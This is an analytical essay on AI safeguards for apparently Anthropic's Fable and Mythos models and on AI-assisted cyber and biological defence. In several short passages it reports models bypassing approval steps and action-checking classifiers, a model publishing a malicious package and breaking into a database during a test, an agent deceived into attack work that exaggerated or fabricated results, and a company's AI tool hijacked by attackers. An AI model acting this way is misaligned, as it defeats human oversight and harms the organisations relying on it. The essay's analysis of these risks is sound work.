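The biology filter was so broad at first because Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 for other work without waiting for a more precise filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that a more precise one would have taken weeks or months longer. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's policy with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which let Fable 5 help far more often with medical questions and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

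In cybersecurity, part of the improvement came from changing the rules. Anthropic allowed Opus 5, a general model it released that summer, to search source code for flaws, and then allowed Fable 5.1 to do the same. Anthropic said that searching compiled programs remained off limits. The distinction is practical because people who maintain software normally have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

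Anthropic reports that it gave Fable 5.1 an even wider safety margin because the model was more capable, but that its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A developer can widen the margin and reduce false positives by allowing a whole category of work and drawing a more accurate boundary around the rest.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity:

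*0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55*

Two successive cuts of 60% would leave Fable 5.2 making 16% as many cybersecurity interventions as Fable 5. This figure is rough because Anthropic measured the first cut per session in its coding tool and the second across three products. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Outsiders can't confirm this from the drop in interventions alone and would also need to know the share of attacks that each version missed.

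Anthropic also eased its demand for customers' data. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system in which business customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automatic monitoring still runs on the records, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. This should work well when a criminal steals an honest company's password, but it is weaker if the company itself is the attacker, because its own staff would be reviewing the evidence.

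By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still listed 30-day retention as the default for Mythos, with exceptions for some vetted security customers who already had stricter privacy terms. Security teams outside the vetting programme could also use the model indirectly through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, which runs on Mythos 5.2. It is available to Enterprise customers, who get reports on their own code without open access to the model.

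Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Wider access only partly answers this objection. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets more teams apply and includes Mythos 5.1 at every level of access, but Anthropic still chooses among the applicants, and its public models continue to block most security work.

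### Judging a model through its filters

The fallback makes Fable hard for outsiders to test because another model writes some of the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. A drop that large suggests that the test counted many blocked questions as wrong.

A second test gives some idea of how often professional work triggers the safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8, for a total of 22.0%. If *x* is the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 handled, then:

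*22.8 × (1 − x) + 17.6 × x = 22.0, so x ≈ 15%*

That is at least three times the rate Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions, though the two aren't directly comparable because one is per difficult test task and the other is per session. The score with the safeguards on is more useful to a buyer because it describes the product on sale. Someone assessing the danger of stolen weights needs the score without safeguards.

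Anthropic now publishes some of this difference itself. In a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points comes mostly from the safeguards, with some chance variation. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The evidence on jailbreaks has become harder to compare over time. In June Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, after tests by its own staff and outside organisations. The September statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks rated high rather than critical. The versions would be easier to compare if Anthropic published the number of jailbreaks found at each severity level.

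Readers also cannot tell from Anthropic's figures how many attacks the safeguards prevented. The firmest result is that Anthropic sold a model with dangerous abilities to the general public and most customers could use it without running into the new filters, although security staff and biologists often could not.

The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos were built to stop misuse, so customers shouldn't expect Fable to be more careful with its permissions when it works as an agent. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 better aligned than Mythos 5 on most measures, but the newer model still sometimes bypassed approval steps and the classifiers that check an agent's actions.

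## Using AI to strengthen defences

Filters, vetting and refusals try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people or systems that would misuse them. Attackers will probably be able to download models as capable as Mythos 5 before long, so defensive AI is meant to reduce what they can damage when those measures fail.

### The case for preparing

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this approach adaptation and compare it to preparing for the warming that emissions cuts don't prevent. Part of their argument is that as a capability gets cheaper, a government that wants to restrict it has to watch more and more developers, eventually including individuals. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also get in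 the way of honest users. Repairing the React server hinders only attackers, while a filter that blocks exploits also hinders the engineer responsible for it.

Adaptation can take effect before, during or after an attack. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid. Agreements between countries to catch and prosecute attackers may discourage them from trying, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Fixing the grid's software makes an attack less likely to succeed (defence). If the power goes out anyway, backup generators in hospitals save lives, whether or not AI was involved (remedy).

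The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting a particular AI ability gets harder over time. The most advanced model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A rule for whoever trains the largest models can therefore keep applying to a few companies, while a rule against any model that could help a novice hack the power grid would have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

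Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Delaying open releases can lengthen the buffer, and so can forecasting a capability before it arrives, which lets defenders start earlier. Toner therefore supports some restrictions on access, but to give defenders time to prepare rather than as a permanent solution.

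Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* They argue that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, which one cheaper training method could break, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software to find what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could download them too, but fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

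The precedent is encouraging, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. When internet worms were new, teenagers could knock major websites offline. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be most at risk this time. They say governments tend to neglect resilience because it takes money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a model may take only one order to one company.

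In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, but only if they don't give a central authority more control. He calls this defensive acceleration. He worries that an institution strong enough to protect everyone may itself become a danger. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is defensive, but it doesn't meet his condition about central control because one company chooses who takes part.

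The objection Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. If superhuman AI is only a few years away, governments may have to slow down dangerous work as well as speed up defences. He would start with legal liability, possibly extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals and power companies a strong reason to secure their systems. If convinced that liability was too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Toner is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years.

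### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library for encrypting connections. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in how wolfSSL checked certificates, the digital documents websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

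AI has made this first stage much faster. Anthropic's tools help Claude map a project's code, start other agents to search parts of it, and sort through what they find. A search that would take a specialist weeks can run on hundreds of projects at once.

After that, the work depends much more on people. Someone from Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The people who maintain the software, often volunteers, then design a fix that doesn't break anything else. AI can draft and test a patch, but the maintainers remain responsible for the code afterwards. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

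wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the certificate flaw, but publishing a fix doesn't repair the devices. A company that makes routers, for example, has to put the new version of the library into its own software, test it and send out an update, and then the router's owner has to install it. Until then, the device is in the patch gap, and attackers can learn from the fix. Finders usually keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

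Coordination is harder when a flaw affects several companies' products. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a set of flaws disclosed in October 2026 with the flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky made public in 2008. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same basic software for flaws.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that better ways of finding flaws wouldn't help without a system for sending signed updates to devices. Even with one, organisations can be very slow to change. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of data, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

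### Tests of automated repair

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see how much of this work AI could do without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the challenge, describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and fix flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams took part in the semifinal and seven reached the final.

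In the final, the organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source software. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams' systems together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's results announcement gives higher rates, 86% and 68%. Those rates match 54 and 43 out of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, so the announcement probably used 63 as the total instead of 70. Both sets of rates are much higher than in the 2024 semifinal, where the systems found 37% and patched 25%.

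The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws but for none of those in C, which much of the internet's basic software is written in. Success on planted flaws therefore doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task also needs care, because a task could be proving that a flaw exists or assessing a report, as well as writing a patch. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total. Dividing that by the 54 different flaws they patched, planted and real, gives:

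*359,000 / (43 + 11) ≈ $6,650 per patched flaw*

Seven teams were duplicating one another's work, so a single system would probably cost less. Either amount is small compared with the cost of a successful attack on a hospital.

Google has applied similar systems to software in everyday use. In July 2025 it said that its agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in the database SQLite that only attackers knew about and were preparing to exploit. CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that writes repairs, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025. It checked its own patches for new errors, but researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers.

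### Project Glasswing's numbers

Finding serious flaws had become fairly easy even before Mythos. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners to use on their own software. Within about a month, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

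Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often fix their own products without publishing details. Anthropic's separate search of open-source software is easier to follow. The table uses figures from its vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
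| Suspected | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Only 1,862 went through the firms, which had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Some of the other confirmed flaws may be duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are still waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

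The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched has doubled. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or 6%, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded at the time. By November it was 12%. But the number of reported flaws without a patch also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that speed, clearing the existing reports would take almost four years:

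*4,458 / 3.24 ≈ 1,376 days*

That estimate is too pessimistic if many of the reports turn out to be mistaken or maintainers have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing, but it still shows where the delay is. Companies moved much faster on their own code, where they didn't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

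### How good are the reports?

Security firms reviewed only 17% of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic says that 94.2% of those were real. That figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code.

Claude also tends to overstate how serious the flaws are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They agreed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers with limited time need to know how serious a flaw is almost as much as whether it is real.

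curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, has fared much worse than the 94.2% would lead one to expect. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws. curl may be unusual because people have already searched its code thoroughly, but its maintainers still had to read the 19 reports they rejected. In October they began sending low- and medium-severity reports to their public issue tracker because they were receiving so many.

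VulnCheck argues that Project Glasswing has overwhelmed maintainers and achieved little, counting only 217 fixed flaws against Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the number marked as fixed on Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, which may help explain its harsh conclusion, but it is right about the pressure on maintainers. Duplicates on the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

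Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His team checks each flaw and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. He has an interest in presenting his own service well, and 15 projects are easier to deal with than 680. Still, a hundred well-tested reports will probably do more good than another thousand suspected flaws.

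In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that so few of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws and digital fingerprints of others, so that outsiders can later check what it knew and when. Most of the partners' work remains private. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw has no fix, but it also makes the most impressive results the hardest to verify.

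More money is going into the search. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, after $4 million in direct donations. Credits can help a project sort reports and test patches, but they don't give volunteers an income. Funding more maintainers would address the slowest stage more directly.

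### Which side gains more?

Attackers don't need outside reviewers or a maintainer's approval, and they can use the first flaw that works even if their tool also reports 20 false ones. Defenders have advantages such as the source code, legal access to the systems and the ability to protect everyone with a single repair, but these help only if the repair arrives in time.

A simple sum shows how delays can use up the adaptation buffer. Count from the day defenders find a flaw, and suppose attackers get a model that can find it 180 days later:

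*days at risk = checking + patching + installing − 180*

If checking takes 20 days, patching 14 and installing 60, the owners finish 86 days before the attackers get their model. If a backlog stretches checking to 150 days, the owners are at risk for 44 days. These figures are invented, apart from the two weeks for patching, but they show why a better search tool may help less than expected. Finding more flaws lengthens the queue unless checking also gets faster.

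In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had persuaded the agent that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. It did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, although it also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. The case shows that AI can do much of the work in an attack, but it doesn't show how many attacks failed because the attackers lacked a better model.

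Evidence on whether attackers use the flaws that Claude found is harder to interpret. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the useful ones first, which was the purpose of the project. The count also leaves out flaws still kept secret and attacks nobody noticed.

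None of this settles whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall, and an average over all organisations would hide the differences between them. A large software company with its own engineers and automatic updates has probably gained already. A hospital with old equipment may be worse off, because a patch protects it only after somebody installs it, while an attacker can use the published flaw immediately.

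### The victim's own AI

AI tools that companies install can give attackers another way in. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools.

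Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new, and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI makes criminals more capable, but stronger evidence that a company should treat each AI tool as something an attacker may try to take over.

Defensive tools deserve particular care because they often need broad access. A scanner that reads all of a company's code locates its weak points, and an agent that installs patches can change the software. Someone who takes control of either gets much of what an intruder would normally spend weeks looking for. The limits that protect an email assistant apply here too. A scanner can work on a copy of the code with no internet connection, and a separate program can install only the patches that an engineer has approved. These limits slow the work somewhat,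 which defenders may be reluctant to accept when they're rushing to fix a flaw.

### Defending against biological attacks

Someone who asks an AI system how to make a virus still has to obtain materials, use laboratory equipment and learn practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger defences at those later steps. One such defence is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check each order against known dangerous sequences.

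AI can make these checks easier to evade. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so their sequences looked less familiar. Existing screening software missed many of the new designs. After updates, it caught an average of 97% of those judged most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they could only estimate which would still be harmful. Even with better software, a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen its orders.

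Early detection helps against both biological attacks and natural outbreaks. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak nine days earlier means the response can start when there are an eighth as many cases. AI might help by spotting unusual patterns in wastewater or hospital records, though a health department still needs people to investigate any alerts and the authority to act on them.

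Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends in two months because buildings filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus and 60% follow simple advice about masks and staying at home. A rough calculation shows how such measures can work together. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filtered air halves that number, and 60% of infected people avoid infecting anyone:

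*new infections per case = 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6*

With filters and isolation together, the result is below 1, so the outbreak shrinks. With only the filters it would be 1.5, and with only the isolation 1.2, so the outbreak would keep growing. Filters also work against a virus nobody has seen before, and they don't depend on AI.

Vaccines and drugs take longer. Anthropic reports that its protein specialists did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 targets produced strong candidates. But candidates still have to go through laboratory tests, trials and manufacturing, so faster design does little to shorten the whole process if trials take most of the time. Toner therefore recommends preparing some of the later stages in advance, with medicines that work against many viruses, spare manufacturing capacity and stocks of protective equipment.

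There is much less evidence for AI in biological defence than in software defence. The protein results show that AI can speed up one stage, but not that it would shorten a real epidemic. Buterin's outbreak is imaginary, and Toner says she is not an expert in biosecurity. Mistakes are also harder to repair than in software, so there is good reason to keep restricting AI help with dangerous biology even if restrictions on hacking tools become less useful.

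### Can the defending AI be trusted?

Fixing a security flaw protects against misaligned AI systems as well as human attackers. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal through a flaw in the portal's access controls, and fixing that flaw would have closed the route to both. But if people rely on AI to make the repairs, a misaligned system could leave some flaws in place or add new ones.

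Mythos 5, the model Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's partners, published a malicious package and broke into a real company's database during a test. Nothing suggests that it has sabotaged a partner's software, but its behaviour in that test is a reason not to give it unsupervised control of important systems.

Defenders can reduce the risk by checking the AI's work instead of trusting its motives. A patch is ordinary code, so engineers can read it, test it and have a different model look for problems. For small, critical programs, they may be able to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. But careful checking takes time from people who already can't keep up with the reports, and an overloaded team that accepts patches without reading them loses this protection.

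In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight raises a broader objection to relying on one developer's safe AI to guard against dangerous ones. If the guardian has limited abilities, a more capable attacker may outsmart it. If it only answers questions or follows orders, it may lose to an agent that pursues its own goals, and if it has little access to the world, it can't intervene. Removing these limits would make it much more dangerous if it is misaligned. Even a well-aligned guardian could lose if making it safe left it slower or less capable than its rivals.

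dynomight sees only a few ways out, none of them comforting. The guardian could stop anyone else from building advanced AI, or have such a head start that nobody catches up. Otherwise, people would have to hope that the safest systems are also as capable as the most dangerous ones.

Barak replies that a misaligned system's power matters only relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, whose weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago but don't today. If many actors have superhuman AI, the systems working on defence can hold back the attackers as long as they have a large enough advantage in computing power. He also thinks that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, so a somewhat more intelligent attacker wouldn't necessarily be able to destroy civilisation.

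Much of the defensive work already under way doesn't require an AI that can defeat an attacker directly. A narrow system can look for flaws in a power company's software for months before an attack, and the repairs keep working after the system is switched off. They can block a particular route even if the attacker is far more intelligent. This approach is weaker against an attacker that can find entirely new routes faster than people can close them, and it does little against a biological threat that has no ready countermeasure.

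Barak's reply also assumes that the defending systems are on the defenders' side. If most of them come from a few companies that use similar training, the same hidden fault could affect many at once, and the apparent advantage in computing power could disappear when defenders needed it most. Using models from different developers would help only if they didn't share the fault, so defenders would still need alignment training that works.
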